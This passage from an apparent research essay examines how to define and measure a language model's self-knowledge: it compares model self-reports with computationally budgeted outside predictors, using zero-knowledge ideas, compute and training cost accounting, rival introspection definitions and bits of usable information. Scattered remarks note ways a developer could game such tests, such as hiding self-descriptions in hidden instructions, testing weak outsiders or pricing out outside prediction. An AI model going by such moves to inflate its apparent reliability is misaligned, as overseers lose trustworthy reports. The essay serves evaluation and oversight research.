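In 2006, Silvio Micali and Rafael Pass introduced a stricter notion, precise zero knowledge, which counts the steps. As Pass explains it, whatever a verifier can see in t steps with the prover's help, it must be able to reconstruct alone in, say, 2t steps. The simulated views must still be indistinguishable from real ones, and the simulator must also meet this condition:

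steps the simulator takes to produce a view ≤ p(n, t)

Here t is the number of steps the verifier takes in that particular view, n is the length of the statement, and p is a fixed function such as 2t. The condition must hold for every outcome of the simulator's coin tosses.

An older refinement, knowledge tightness, compared the simulator's average running time with the verifier's worst-case running time. Pass shows why this standard is too loose. Suppose a verifier takes n steps in 99% of conversations and n⁵⁰ steps in the rest. A simulator that always takes n⁵⁰ steps meets the standard, but running it instead of talking to the prover would nearly always take the verifier far more steps.

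The simulator for the graph protocol isn't precise either. It may discard an attempt in which the verifier computed for a long time and then output one in which the verifier answered quickly. *Precise Concurrent Zero Knowledge*, by Pandey, Pass and colleagues, describes how Micali and Pass dealt with this. Their simulator times the verifier's first run, rewinds the verifier, and cuts off the second run if it takes longer than the first. It then outputs the view from the first run, so the total time stays proportional to the time in that view.

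Pandey and colleagues studied verifiers that hold many conversations at once. For a verifier that takes t steps, the best earlier simulators could take about t² steps, and they reduced this to about t^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. Even that can be a lot for an overseer with a fixed budget. With t = 10¹² and ε = 0.1, the simulator takes about 16 times as many steps as the verifier, ignoring constants.

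Precise zero knowledge also protects facts that are feasible but laborious to compute. Pass gives the example of a researcher who has found a correlation in a public database after a great deal of work, and wants to prove the finding without making it easier for others to discover further correlations. Ordinary zero knowledge doesn't guarantee this if the further correlations take only polynomial time to find. Facts about a language model are often of this kind, since anyone with the weights and enough compute can work out what it will do.

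This is the closest notion in cryptography to a rule that gives the outsider as much computation as the model used. However, it bases the simulator's budget on the work of the verifier, who receives the messages, while that rule bases the budget on the work of the model, which sends them. An overseer does almost no work to read a 50-token report. If the outsider's budget were twice that work, nearly any report that an outsider couldn't guess immediately would count as knowledge. The two budgets agree if the overseer runs the model, because the model's computation is then part of the overseer's work.

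Precise zero knowledge also suggests setting the budget separately for each question. Suppose a model answers 99 questions in 100 tokens each and reasons for 50,000 tokens on one more. A budget based on the longest answer would give the outsider 500 times what the model used on each of the other questions. Even a budget based on the average, 599 tokens, would give the outsider about six times what the model used on each of those.

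### Four ways to set the budget

Song and colleagues propose giving the outsider no more computation than the model used to produce its report. This suits an overseer who must choose between asking the model and getting an answer elsewhere with the same amount of computation. However, the result depends on how efficiently the model works. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning where 100 would do, the outsider's budget grows a hundredfold, and equally accurate reports may fail the test. A developer can also help a model pass by moving some of its work outside the computation that is counted. For example, the model could work out a description of its own habits in advance and store it in its hidden instructions. Each later report would then take only a few tokens, and an outsider who can't see the description would have to rediscover it within the same small budget.

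Li gives both sides equal resources for training as well as for answering. Researchers who compare two models need some rule like this, because otherwise the one with more practice may win. But the result can still depend on how much training both get, and on what counts as training. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, models learned to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B's activations, and another model scored their descriptions out of 100. After full training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on its own features and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. With only 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% of its final score and Qwen reached 35% of its own, so the gap was about 30 points instead of 6. Researchers could therefore choose the amount of training that best supports their view, whether they want to demonstrate self-knowledge or cast doubt on it.

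The same experiment included a larger outsider, Llama-3.1-70B, which needed an extra layer to translate the smaller model's activations into its own format. It scored 63.9 when this layer started with random values and 74.1 when the researchers had first prepared the layer on ordinary text, so skipping that preparation would make the outsider look about ten points worse. But on whole activations instead of single features, preparation raised the larger model's score from 12.6 to 33.8, still below Llama-3.1-8B's 49.7.

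The budget could also be whatever the overseer can afford. This is the most useful choice for a particular decision, since it doesn't matter to a small auditor that a large company could have predicted the model's behavior without asking it. But whoever sets the budget can influence the result by understating what the overseer could spend. A developer can also make outside predictions unaffordable by charging for access to its model.

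Finally, researchers can leave the budget open and publish a curve of the best outsider's accuracy at each amount of computation. Anyone can then read off the surplus for their own budget. The curve depends on which outsiders researchers have tried, so a developer could make a model look better by testing weak ones. It could also leave the computation used to train them off the axis. But others can add better outsiders later without agreeing on a new budget. This seems the best general format, especially if researchers mark on the curve how much computation the model used to produce the report and how much the overseer has available.

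### The matching budget

Let m be the model's accuracy about itself, and let a(t) be the highest accuracy of any outsider with access A and budget t. Extra computation can go unused, so a(t) never falls as t rises. The surplus at budget t is m − a(t), and the matching budget is

t* = the smallest t for which a(t) ≥ m

For an outsider with the weights, t* is at most C, the cost of one report, because of the copy. It can be lower, as in this invented case where the model is right about itself on 900 of 1,000 questions:

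| Budget per question | Best outsider's right answers | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| C/10,000 | 600 | 30 points |
| C/100 | 750 | 15 points |
| C/10 | 840 | 6 points |
| 2C/5 | 900 | 0 points |

The matching budget is at most two fifths of C. An outsider might match the model at that budget by running part of the network and reading the answer from its activations. The matching budget alone doesn't show how the surplus shrinks as the outsider's budget grows. Another model could have the same matching budget but keep a 30-point surplus at budgets up to just below it, which would make its reports much more valuable to an overseer with a budget of only C/10.

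The matching budget can change enormously with the outsider's access. The model in the earlier example takes its answers from a cipher with a secret key. If the key has 128 bits and no attack is faster than trying every key, an outsider who can only query the model needs something like 2¹²⁸ steps to find it. An outsider who can find the key in the weights needs only the few thousand steps that it takes to apply the cipher.

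An experiment can set an upper limit on the matching budget, and sometimes that limit is very low. Ji-An and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B a series of sentences, each with one of two labels that depended on the model's own activations, and asked it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same number of examples. Its only input was the average of the numerical codes for each sentence's tokens, taken before the model processed them, and it did about as well as the model or better. Each code contains 4,096 numbers, so classifying a 20-token sentence takes about 90,000 operations. The model uses about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations on a single token, more than 100,000 times as many.

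### A head start of 100,000 tokens

Running one token through a model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Suppose a model with 70 billion weights has already read a conversation of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and answers a question about itself in 50 tokens. An outsider with the weights and the text could run a copy, but the copy would have to read the conversation from the beginning:

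- The model's answer: 2 × 70 × 10⁹ × 50 = 7 × 10¹² operations
- Reading and answering afresh: 2 × 70 × 10⁹ × 100,050 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations

The outsider needs about 2,000 times as much computation. (These figures ignore attention, the part of the network that compares each token with earlier ones. Including it would raise both numbers and reduce the ratio, but for a model of typical shape the ratio would stay above 1,000.)

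The difference arises because the software stores activations from the tokens the model has read. An outsider limited to 7 × 10¹² operations can process only 50 tokens of the conversation, so it never reaches the question. The model could then pass the test easily, but this would hardly show self-knowledge. The model has the same advantage on any question about the conversation, such as the name of a person mentioned near the beginning. A different model that had read the same text would have this advantage too, without any special knowledge of the first model.

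If the outsider also receives the stored activations, a copy can answer in 7 × 10¹² operations, and the gap disappears. The weights and the text already determine the activations, so having them stored only saves the work of recomputing them. An overseer without them does have to do that work, but it is clearer to treat stored activations as part of the access A than to let them create a surplus through the budget.

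They also take up memory, which can run to tens of gigabytes for a conversation of this length. Pass notes that time is only one aspect of computation and that the precise definitions extend to memory. *Post-Quantum Zero-Knowledge with Space-Bounded Simulation* (2022) describes a version by Ning and Du that also requires the simulator's memory use to stay close to the verifier's. A budget for self-reports could similarly state how much each side may store.

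### Spreading the cost of training

If an outsider costs K operations to train and c operations to answer each question, its total cost per question over N questions is

K/N + c

Suppose the model with 70 billion weights now has short conversations, with 200 tokens of input and 50 of output. Running a copy takes 3.5 × 10¹³ operations per question. An overseer could instead train a predictor with 8 billion weights on 30,000 examples of 200 tokens each. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, because working out how to change the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model, for a total of 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations. The trained predictor then takes 3.2 × 10¹² operations to read each question. After about 9,000 questions, training and running the predictor will have taken fewer operations than running the copy.

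The predictor has to learn from records of what the large model did. If the overseer has to create them, running the large model 30,000 times takes about 10¹⁸ operations, several times as many as training the predictor. The predictor then uses less total compute than a copy of the large model only after about 42,000 questions. If the records already exist from ordinary use, they add no compute.

The compute used to collect records can affect how efficient an outsider looks. In the study of conflicting beliefs that Singh and colleagues re-examined, their classifier learned from 450 labelled examples and was then tested on 450 new ones. Each label came from measuring the large model's activations, which requires at least one run of the model. The classifier itself needs almost no computation, but counting the labels, the outsider used at least one model run for each new question. Spread over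 a million questions, the compute for the labels would be negligible.

For a fair comparison, researchers have to choose N before anyone sees the results. The model's working life limits N, because a predictor trained for one model may not work well on its successor.

### Waiting time and hardware

Two computations with the same number of operations can take different amounts of time. A computer can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel, but it has to generate new tokens one after another, because each depends on the one before. If the model with 70 billion weights has 80 layers, a 50-token answer requires about 50 × 80 = 4,000 layers of computation in sequence. An outsider who starts from scratch has to read 100,000 tokens first, but with enough processors this adds only about 80 layers to the sequence. The outsider does 2,000 times as much work but in principle takes only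 about 2% longer.

If a model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it makes a decision, extra processors can't make a copy generate them much faster. An overseer who must approve or block the decision within a minute may be unable to run a copy in time, however much hardware is available. A faster prediction from the model would then be valuable, unless an outsider can predict the decision just as quickly. For decisions like these, the outsider's budget should limit time as well as the number of operations.

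Song and colleagues exclude differences due only to hardware. A simulation that runs on slower machines may cost more money without using more computation. This exclusion makes sense when the question is whether the model has a better method than the outsider, but an overseer with a fixed sum to spend still has to count money. The same amount of computation can cost different amounts. For instance, an operation usually costs more when a model is generating text than when it is reading, because processors that generate one token at a time often have to wait for the weights to arrive from memory.

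### Why budgets date

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that efficiency improves by a factor of two to six per year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their results on 38 tests. They then used this formula:

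capability = k · log(training compute) + b

The number b measures the quality of the training methods. It rose by 0.297 per year among leading models, while k averaged 0.168 across three families of Llama models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168)). The three families gave very different values of k, so the plausible range for this yearly factor runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

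There may be no single rate of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that some improvements help more as compute grows, and that the measured rate depends strongly on the older method chosen for comparison. An outsider trying to match an existing model is also in a different position from a developer at the frontier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year from 2023 to 2025. Part of that drop may be due to a few earlier models that used unusually large amounts of compute for what they could do.

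None of these figures measures how quickly outsiders get better at predicting a particular model, and the estimates from Ho and colleagues cover training, not answering questions. But if, for example, the compute needed to train the predictor with 8 billion weights fell sixfold in a year, the predictor would start to save compute overall after 1,500 questions instead of 9,000, provided the records already existed. If the overseer had to create the records, the number would fall only from 42,000 to about 35,000, because better training methods don't reduce the compute needed to run the large model.

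If the definition admits every possible outsider, the matching budget for a given model and access is fixed, and the best known upper limit on it can only fall as people find better outsiders. If the definition admits only outsiders that somebody knows how to build, the matching budget itself falls with progress. In both cases, a published figure needs a date and a description of the outsiders used, and researchers have to measure again when a new model replaces the old one.

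## How do other definitions of machine self-knowledge compare?

A better outsider can eliminate a model's surplus even if the model doesn't change. Several rival definitions of self-knowledge avoid this problem because they don't involve an outsider. They depend on what caused the report, how the model computed it, or what the model can prove about itself. Others include an outsider but give it different resources.

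### Causal definitions

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the report. They wanted a definition that fits current models without implying consciousness, so they write "internal states" instead of "mental states". They also dropped the requirement of privileged access, following philosophers who think that people work out their own states by applying a general theory of minds to themselves.

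They illustrate the definition with two examples. When they asked Google's Gemini for a poem about elephants and an account of its creative process, the model listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times. It could not do that, so they concluded that it was imitating human writers. They also asked Gemini to judge from a sentence it had written whether its sampling temperature was high or low, a task that Song and colleagues later repeated. The temperature affects the sentence's style, and the model reasons from the style to its answer. They accept a correct answer reached this way as a minimal case of introspection.

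Song and colleagues object with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake up. The person correctly reports having a fever. The fever caused the report, so the report meets the definition, but few people would call this introspection.

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* also points out that it is easy to think of causal processes that shouldn't count. For example, a high temperature might make a model's text so odd that the user writes "your temperature must be high", and the model agrees. The temperature caused this accurate report, but the model only took the user's word for it.

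In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey excludes such cases with four criteria, which *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also adopts:

- Accuracy: the report describes the state correctly.
- Grounding: the report depends causally on the state, so a change in the state would change the report.
- Internality: the influence does not pass through text that the model has already produced.
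- Metacognitive representation: the report comes from an internal representation of the state itself. If the concept of love is active in a model, it is not enough for the model to produce the word "love". It must also represent that it is having a thought about love.

*Introspection in LLMs* adds that the model must build this representation on the spot. Recalling a stored sentence such as "I am moderately certain that I know where the dish is" would not qualify, even if the sentence were true.

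### Definitions that include an outsider

Binder and colleagues define introspection to exclude anything a model could have learned or inferred from its training data. A fact F counts as introspective knowledge for a model M1 if M1 reports F correctly when asked, and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not report F. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" doesn't count, because many models could compute it. "I am GPT-4o" probably doesn't count either, because a developer likely put it in the training data or the instructions. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" could count, unless the training data included examples of the model getting such problems wrong.

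This definition sets no limit on M2's computation. It also concerns one fact at a time, so a lucky guess by M1 could satisfy it. The experiments avoid this problem by comparing accuracy over many questions. In them, M2 received examples of M1's behaviour instead of all of M1's training data, on the assumption that the examples would be about as useful.

Song and colleagues compare the model with any third party that uses the same amount of computation or less and has no special knowledge of the situation. They chose this standard because introspection would be useful mainly for replacing external evaluators, and a report has no practical advantage if an evaluator could produce it with no more computation. They do not require introspection to be perfectly reliable. They also suggest excluding very low-level states, since a shortcut that gave a model the value of one neuron would hardly be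 introspection.

Li's definition of introspection combines a causal condition with a comparison. The model's descriptions of itself must match its behaviour or mechanisms, and changing either the descriptions or what they describe must change the other. The model must also do all this better than another model could with equal resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs.

Li's example is a medical model that tends to adopt whatever diagnosis the user suggests. Its self-description should include this tendency, and should change if training removes the tendency. Conversely, training the model only to describe itself as ignoring users' suggestions should make it ignore them. Li values the causal condition because self-descriptions that follow changes in the model could reveal unintended effects of training. But Li accepts that some training may break the mechanism that produces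 the descriptions, so the link may not hold after every change.

Requiring behaviour to follow the description is unusual. It could make models easier to control, but it also allows a model to make a false description true by acting on it. An overseer who wants to know what the model would have done anyway needs to separate out the description's effect on its behaviour.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* defines "strict privileged access" to a quantity as requiring both that a text-only observer can't infer it and that the model can access it because its internal states encode it. To ensure the observer would fail, the researchers had models repeat one fixed sentence while trying to raise a score computed from their activations. Neither the sentence nor the instructions revealed what the score measured, so an observer couldn't infer it from the text. The definition doesn't limit the observer's compute.

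### How the model computes the report

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, start from the mathematical description of a model's behaviour, called its policy. They write π(a|s) for the probability that the model produces the word a after the text s. For any function f, a model is f-introspective if it can directly and accurately compute

f(π(a|s), s)

If f picks out the second word of the model's answer, for example, the model must be able to name that word without first writing the answer. A broader version, (f, θ)-introspection, also lets f depend on the weights θ, so it covers facts about activations and circuits. The aim was a single framework for earlier definitions, some of which concern behaviour and others internal states.

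The framework also covers questions about what caused a given output. Given an output τ, the model may have to find the hidden input z that makes τ most probable, meaning the z that maximizes π(τ|z, s). This would help an auditor find out whether someone used a particular trick to get a bad answer.

Naphade and colleagues forbid written reasoning, since a model could otherwise write out its answer and read the result. Their definition doesn't compare the model with an outside predictor, so a model could satisfy it for a function anyone can compute, such as whether its answer will be in English. In their experiments, they address this by choosing tasks on which models differ and checking whether other models predict the answer just as well.

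Singh and colleagues require both privileged access and what they call second-order computation. Everything a model does uses its activations, so using them is not enough for introspection. For example, a model uses its activations to judge whether a review is positive, but nobody would call that introspection. Singh and colleagues compare second-order computation to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

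It is hard to tell from a report whether a model does this. Singh and colleagues compare the problem to a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes. Describing the strip as a representation of temperature explains nothing extra unless some larger system uses it as one. They suggest evidence that would support the stronger description of a model's internal signal:

- If the signal means "my processing is abnormal", it should respond to many kinds of abnormality.
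- Other parts of the model should use it, for instance to make an answer more cautious.
- It should track the state it supposedly represents even when the usual cue for that state is missing or misleading.

Ferrara makes a similar distinction but sets a weaker requirement. If someone alters a model's activations, the effect can spread to the output and make certain words more likely, including words that happen to describe the change. Ferrara calls this first-order leakage. In second-order access, one part of the computation reads or summarises the state of another, and the report represents the change instead of merely resulting from it. Ferrara accepts even a simple learned association as second-order access if it carries the right information, whereas Singh and colleagues would also want evidence that the model represents the state as its own.

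To estimate how much of a model's success is due to leakage, Ferrara varies the strength of the alteration. Let m be the average difference between how often the model reports a change on altered runs and on unaltered ones. Let m₀ be the same difference as the alteration's effect on the output shrinks towards zero. The share due to leakage is then

λ = 1 − m₀/m

If the average difference is 20 points but only 5 points remain when the output barely changes, λ is 75%. Ferrara notes that behaviour alone cannot fully separate leakage from access. An alteration that is still active when the model is asked the question may also change how the model processes the question, so some runs remove the alteration before asking.

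### What a machine can prove or believe about itself

Logicians often treat a machine as knowing whatever it can prove. Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, writes Kφ for "the machine knows φ", which means that φ follows from the machine's axioms. The machine could know two important things about itself:

- Its own code: there is a program number m such that, for every sentence φ, the machine knows that Kφ holds exactly when program m lists φ.
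- Its own truthfulness: for every φ, the machine knows that if Kφ holds, then φ is true.

Reinhardt showed that no truthful machine capable of basic arithmetic can know both its own code and its own truthfulness. A version of the liar paradox shows why. If m is the program that lists what the machine knows, one can construct a sentence G that is true exactly when m never lists G. A machine that knew its code and its truthfulness could reason that if it knew G, G would be true, so m would never list G and the machine would not know G. It could conclude that it doesn't know G, so m never lists G and G is true. But the machine has then proved G, so it does know G, which is a contradiction.

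Carlson proved that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, without knowing which code. Alexander constructed a truthful machine that knows its code but doesn't know that it is truthful. For each number n, he wrote a set of axioms that includes the rules of arithmetic and the claim that the machine's knowledge is exactly what program n lists. Given n, a computer can build another program that lists everything these axioms imply. A theorem of Kleene's implies that the two programs list the same things for some n, so the claim is true for the machine built with that n.

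The hard part is finding axioms about the machine that are true and free of contradiction. The machine knows its code because one of the axioms states it, and anyone with the same axioms could prove everything the machine can. The account also ignores how long a proof takes, so it can't represent a computational advantage over an outsider.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, replaces proof with probability. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day. The probabilities act as market prices, and no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss. Let Pₙ(φ) be the probability of φ on day n. The introspection theorem concerns a sequence of statements φₙ that a program can write out efficiently, and limits aₙ and bₙ. In slightly simplified form:

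- If Pₙ(φₙ) is clearly between aₙ and bₙ, the inductor gives the statement "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" a probability close to 1.
- If Pₙ(φₙ) is clearly outside those limits, it gives the statement a probability close to 0.

The remaining errors shrink towards zero as the days pass, but the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular day.

Logical inductors also handle a version of the liar paradox, in which a sentence is true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below 80% on day n. The inductor's probabilities for such sentences approach 80%, and no efficient trader can determine which side of 80% they fall on. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) concludes that inductors can have accurate beliefs about their own current beliefs without paradox. It also shows that inductors learn to trust their future beliefs, in a limited sense.

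Here too, the theorem doesn't compare the inductor with anyone else. An outsider with enough computing power does better on the paradoxical sentences, because it can run the inductor through day n, see which side of 80% the probability fell on, and so tell whether the sentence is true. If a pattern in the inductor's beliefs holds every day, a second logical inductor will learn it too, because inductors learn to predict the results of long computations. The first inductor might have an advantage when the pattern changes unpredictably, since it has its own current probabilities available.

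### Five cases

The definitions disagree most clearly on particular cases. In all of these the model's report is true, and outsiders can read the text but cannot run a copy of the model:

1. Temperature: a model writes a wild sentence, reads it and concludes that its temperature is high.
2. Memorised description: a model describes itself as a transformer because it learned this in training.
3. Self-simulation: when asked whether its answer to a prompt would be an even number, a model silently works out the answer and reports whether it is even. Outsiders with records of the model's behaviour predict this less accurately.
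4. Costly probe: a model reports an internal state that an outsider could read from the activations only with far more computation than the model used.
5. Cheap outsider: a model's internal state leads it to report that it would refuse to help build a bomb, which anyone could have guessed.

A dagger marks verdicts that the researchers state or that follow directly from their examples. The other verdicts come from applying each definition as worded. "If second-order" means the model must also represent the state as its own. The table extends the logical inductor's standard of long-run accuracy from probabilities to other facts.

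| Definition | Temperature | Memorised description | Self-simulation | Costly probe | Cheap outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Yes† | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lindsey | No† | No† | If second-order | If second-order | If second-order |
| Binder and colleagues | No | No† | Yes† | Yes | No† |
| Song and colleagues | No† | If private | If outsiders can't submit the prompt | Yes† | No† |
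| Li | No | No | No† | Yes | No |
| Naphade and colleagues | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singh and colleagues | No | No | No† | If second-order | No |
| Ferrara | No† | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alexander | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Logical Induction* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simulation test (accuracy version) | No | If private | If outsiders can't submit the prompt | Yes | No |

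In the temperature case, most of the definitions reject the model's report, but for different reasons. Lindsey rejects it because the temperature influences it through text the model has written, while Song and colleagues reject it because anyone else could read that text. If the model writes its sentence in a private scratchpad, Lindsey's criterion still excludes the report, but Song and colleagues' may not, since an outsider who can't see the scratchpad may no longer be able to match it. Comșa and Shanahan see little difference between private and public reasoning, since they compare a hidden chain of thought to a person's inner monologue. Li also allows a little written reasoning, as long as another model couldn't reconstruct the explanation from the writing alone.

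Whether a memorised description counts as self-knowledge can depend on who else has it. Suppose a developer tests a model, finds that it is weak at tax law, and trains it on an unpublished note saying so. Customers who ask about tax law then get information they couldn't have worked out with a small budget, so the report passes the simulation test. It fails under Binder and colleagues' definition, because M2 receives the training data, including the note. Comșa and Shanahan would also reject it. The weakness caused the report through the developer's tests, but their definition requires the report to rest on the model's activity when it answers. The model could keep repeating the note even if it later improved at tax law.

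Researchers cannot always tell this case from the others. Singh and colleagues point out that the models in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment may have stored facts about their preferences during training and then recalled them.

The definitions disagree most about self-simulation. Binder and colleagues suggest it as a natural mechanism for introspection. Singh and colleagues agree that it involves privileged access, but they see nothing second-order in it, because the model works out an ordinary answer and checks whether it is even. Self-simulation seems to meet Ferrara's weaker requirement, since a later part of the computation uses the result of an earlier part. Li rejects it by assuming that another model could run the same simulation, which the rules for these five cases don't allow. Even without a copy of the model, an outsider who may submit the prompt can see the answer with about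 the same amount of computation. So part of this dispute is about access, and that part would disappear if everyone stated what the outsider may do.

When only an inefficient probe can read the state, the report counts as self-knowledge under nearly all the definitions. If someone invented an efficient probe, the report would fail the simulation test and the definition from Song and colleagues. It would still satisfy the causal definition, because the state would still have caused the report.

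The case where an efficient outsider could produce the same report separates definitions that require an advantage over someone else from those that don't. Under Alexander's standard and the logical inductor's, the report counts as self-knowledge, as does nearly everything else in the table, because both standards depend on what the machine can prove or accurately believe, regardless of whether anyone else could do the same.

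### The case for a causal definition

If self-knowledge is supposed to be a property of the model, the best argument for a causal definition seems to be that this knowledge should not vanish because somebody publishes the model's weights or trains a better predictor. In the same way, a patient with a broken leg knows that it hurts, even though a doctor looking at the X-ray may be just as certain. If a scanner could one day detect pain more reliably than patients report it, patients would lose an advantage over other people but would still know as much about themselves.

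A causal link also matters in practice when the model changes. Suppose a model refuses 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests and always reports that it would refuse. An outsider who always predicts a refusal is also right 990 times, so the surplus is zero. Then someone tampers with the weights, and the model refuses only 100 of the requests. If the model's reports depend on the same internal state as its refusals, they should change too, and might be right 950 times. The outsider, who still predicts a refusal every time, is right only 100 times.

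The surplus has risen from zero to 85 points, though the causal link was there from the start. The simulation test missed the link because the test measures one fixed model on a fixed distribution of inputs. An overseer could have found it by altering the state and checking whether the reports changed with it. The overseer could also run the simulation test on a mixture of normal and altered models without telling the outsider which is which. Li's warning applies to both methods, since an alteration might damage the reports along with the behaviour.

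A defender can also reply to the thermometer objection that the person who reads the thermometer does know they have a fever, even though anyone else could have learned it the same way. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers think people generally know their own minds by inference, and they direct their criticism at claims of a special capacity for inspecting internal states. Comșa and Shanahan make no such claim. Their example is a model that judges its own uncertainty by producing several answers and comparing them. Anyone who can query the model could do the same, but if the model did it privately before answering, users would get a more trustworthy answer without having to ask for one.

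The objection about odd causal processes is harder to answer. The model that repeats a user's guess about its temperature meets both of Comșa and Shanahan's conditions, at least as they first state them. Lindsey's grounding criterion helps, because a report that only repeats the user's guess would not change if the temperature changed and the user's message stayed the same. A causal definition also needs a measure of how strong the causal link is. In the temperature experiment by Song and colleagues, the models' reports mostly followed the wording of the prompt, and such a weak link between temperature and report would be of little use to an overseer.

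With these repairs, a causal definition could provide the condition on the model that the simulation test lacks. An extractor is less suitable because it can recover a fact from a model whose reports ignore that fact. To show a causal link, researchers have to change the fact and see whether the report changes.

Li treats privileged access as a measurable sign that a report has an internal source. The inference is reasonable when a model beats strong outsiders who have the same text, since its reports must then contain information the outsiders didn't get from that text. But that information could be an unpublished note from training that no longer describes the model. A model that doesn't beat the outsiders may still be reporting its actual state, as in the bomb example, where the outsiders guess right.

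## Can the extra information be measured in bits?

The accuracy test can miss the value of a report, as in the earlier example, where the model and the outsider each answered 750 of 1,000 questions correctly and the 500 answers on which they agreed were all correct. Graded measures avoid this problem by comparing what the outsider can do with and without the report. Many give the difference in bits.

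### Help for the simulator

In 1985, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed counting knowledge in bits: a conversation conveys at most k bits if some simulator's output overlaps with it by at least about 2⁻ᵏ, where an overlap of 1 means that the two distributions are identical. Goldreich and Petrank (1997) show in *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity* that this measure can understate what the verifier learns. Suppose a prover tosses a coin and either sends nothing or reveals a route that visits every point of a large graph once, which is generally very hard to find. A simulator that always sends nothing has an overlap of one half, so by this measure the prover gives away only one bit, even though the verifier has an even chance of receiving the solution to a hard problem. Goldwasser and colleagues left the proposal out of the journal version of their paper.

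Goldreich and Petrank instead give the simulator a helper with unlimited computing power. The knowledge complexity of a conversation is the number of bits that an efficient simulator needs from the helper to imitate it. This number can't exceed the length of the prover's messages, because the helper could send those. A yes-or-no self-report therefore conveys at most one bit. They also consider a simulator that gets no help but has to produce a good imitation in only a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of its attempts. If the simulator with the helper may fail up to half the time, the two definitions differ by at most four bits.

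The helper has to be able to base its hint on the conversation. In one protocol, the prover sends a single bit, but no polynomial-length hint written in advance would let a simulator reproduce it. Similarly, a hint about a model's refusals, if written in advance, would have to cover every request the overseer might choose.

Many small answers can also together reveal a large secret. Suppose a prover reveals the last binary digit of a square root modulo N of any suitable number the verifier picks. Each answer conveys at most one bit, but the verifier can factor N after receiving as many answers as N has binary digits. In another example, the verifier can use the number it receives to generate more numbers of the same kind, so further messages add nothing.

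Like the look-alike test, knowledge complexity measures how hard a message is to imitate, whether or not the message concerns the target fact.

### Better predictions

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information by how much it improves predictions. If a predictor gives probability p to the answer that turns out to be correct, its loss is −log₂ p. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 50%, 0.15 bits for 90% and 3.3 bits for 10%. Let V be the set of predictors that an outsider may use, such as all programs within a certain budget, and let F be the target fact. Then

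H_V(F | x) = the lowest average loss of any predictor in V that sees x

The conditional V-information is the amount by which the report R lowers this loss for an outsider who already has the input x:

I_V(R → F | x) = H_V(F | x) − H_V(F | x, R)

The extra information is never negative, because V must include predictors that ignore the report. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives Shannon's conditional mutual information, which is zero for an outsider who also has the weights and the seed.

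When V is limited, computation can increase V-information. In Shannon's theory, by contrast, processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about anything else, a result called the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. The encrypted message and the plain text carry the same Shannon information, since unlimited computation can turn either into the other. But a program that only analyses ordinary language can predict almost nothing from the encrypted version, so decryption raises the V-information. A self-report is also computed from things the outsider may already have, and it can raise the V-information in the same way.

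The accuracy surplus can only fall as the outsider's budget grows, but V-information can rise before it falls. An outsider too simple to understand English gains nothing from a written report, while a somewhat more capable one may gain a lot. An outsider that can run a copy of the model and observe the target fact directly gains nothing from the report.

### A gain of 0.27 bits

Suppose the best outsider in V gives 70% to its preferred answer on every yes-or-no question, and is right 70% of the time. Its forecasts are calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. After reading the report, it gives 85% and is right 85% of the time:

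- Before: −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits
- After: −0.85 log₂ 0.85 − 0.15 log₂ 0.15 ≈ 0.61 bits

The report reduces the outsider's average loss by about 0.27 bits per question, but this gain depends on calibration. If the outsider gave 99% confidence while being right 85% of the time, its average loss would be 1.01 bits, higher than before it read the report.

The same rise in accuracy can be worth different numbers of bits. Suppose the report makes the outsider certain on half of the questions and leaves it at 70% on the rest. It is again right 85% of the time, but its average loss falls from 0.88 bits to 0.44, so the report is worth 0.44 bits. In the example at the start of this section, the outsider is right on 750 questions both before and after seeing the model's answers. If it gave 75% to every answer at first, its average loss was 0.81 bits. Afterwards, it is certain about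 500 answers and completely unsure about the other 500, so its average loss is 0.5 bits. The reports are therefore worth 0.31 bits per question, even though they correct none of the outsider's mistakes.

A report that is always wrong about a yes-or-no fact gives an outsider as much information as one that is always right, because the outsider can learn to reverse it. An overseer who wants to take reports at face value also has to check their accuracy.

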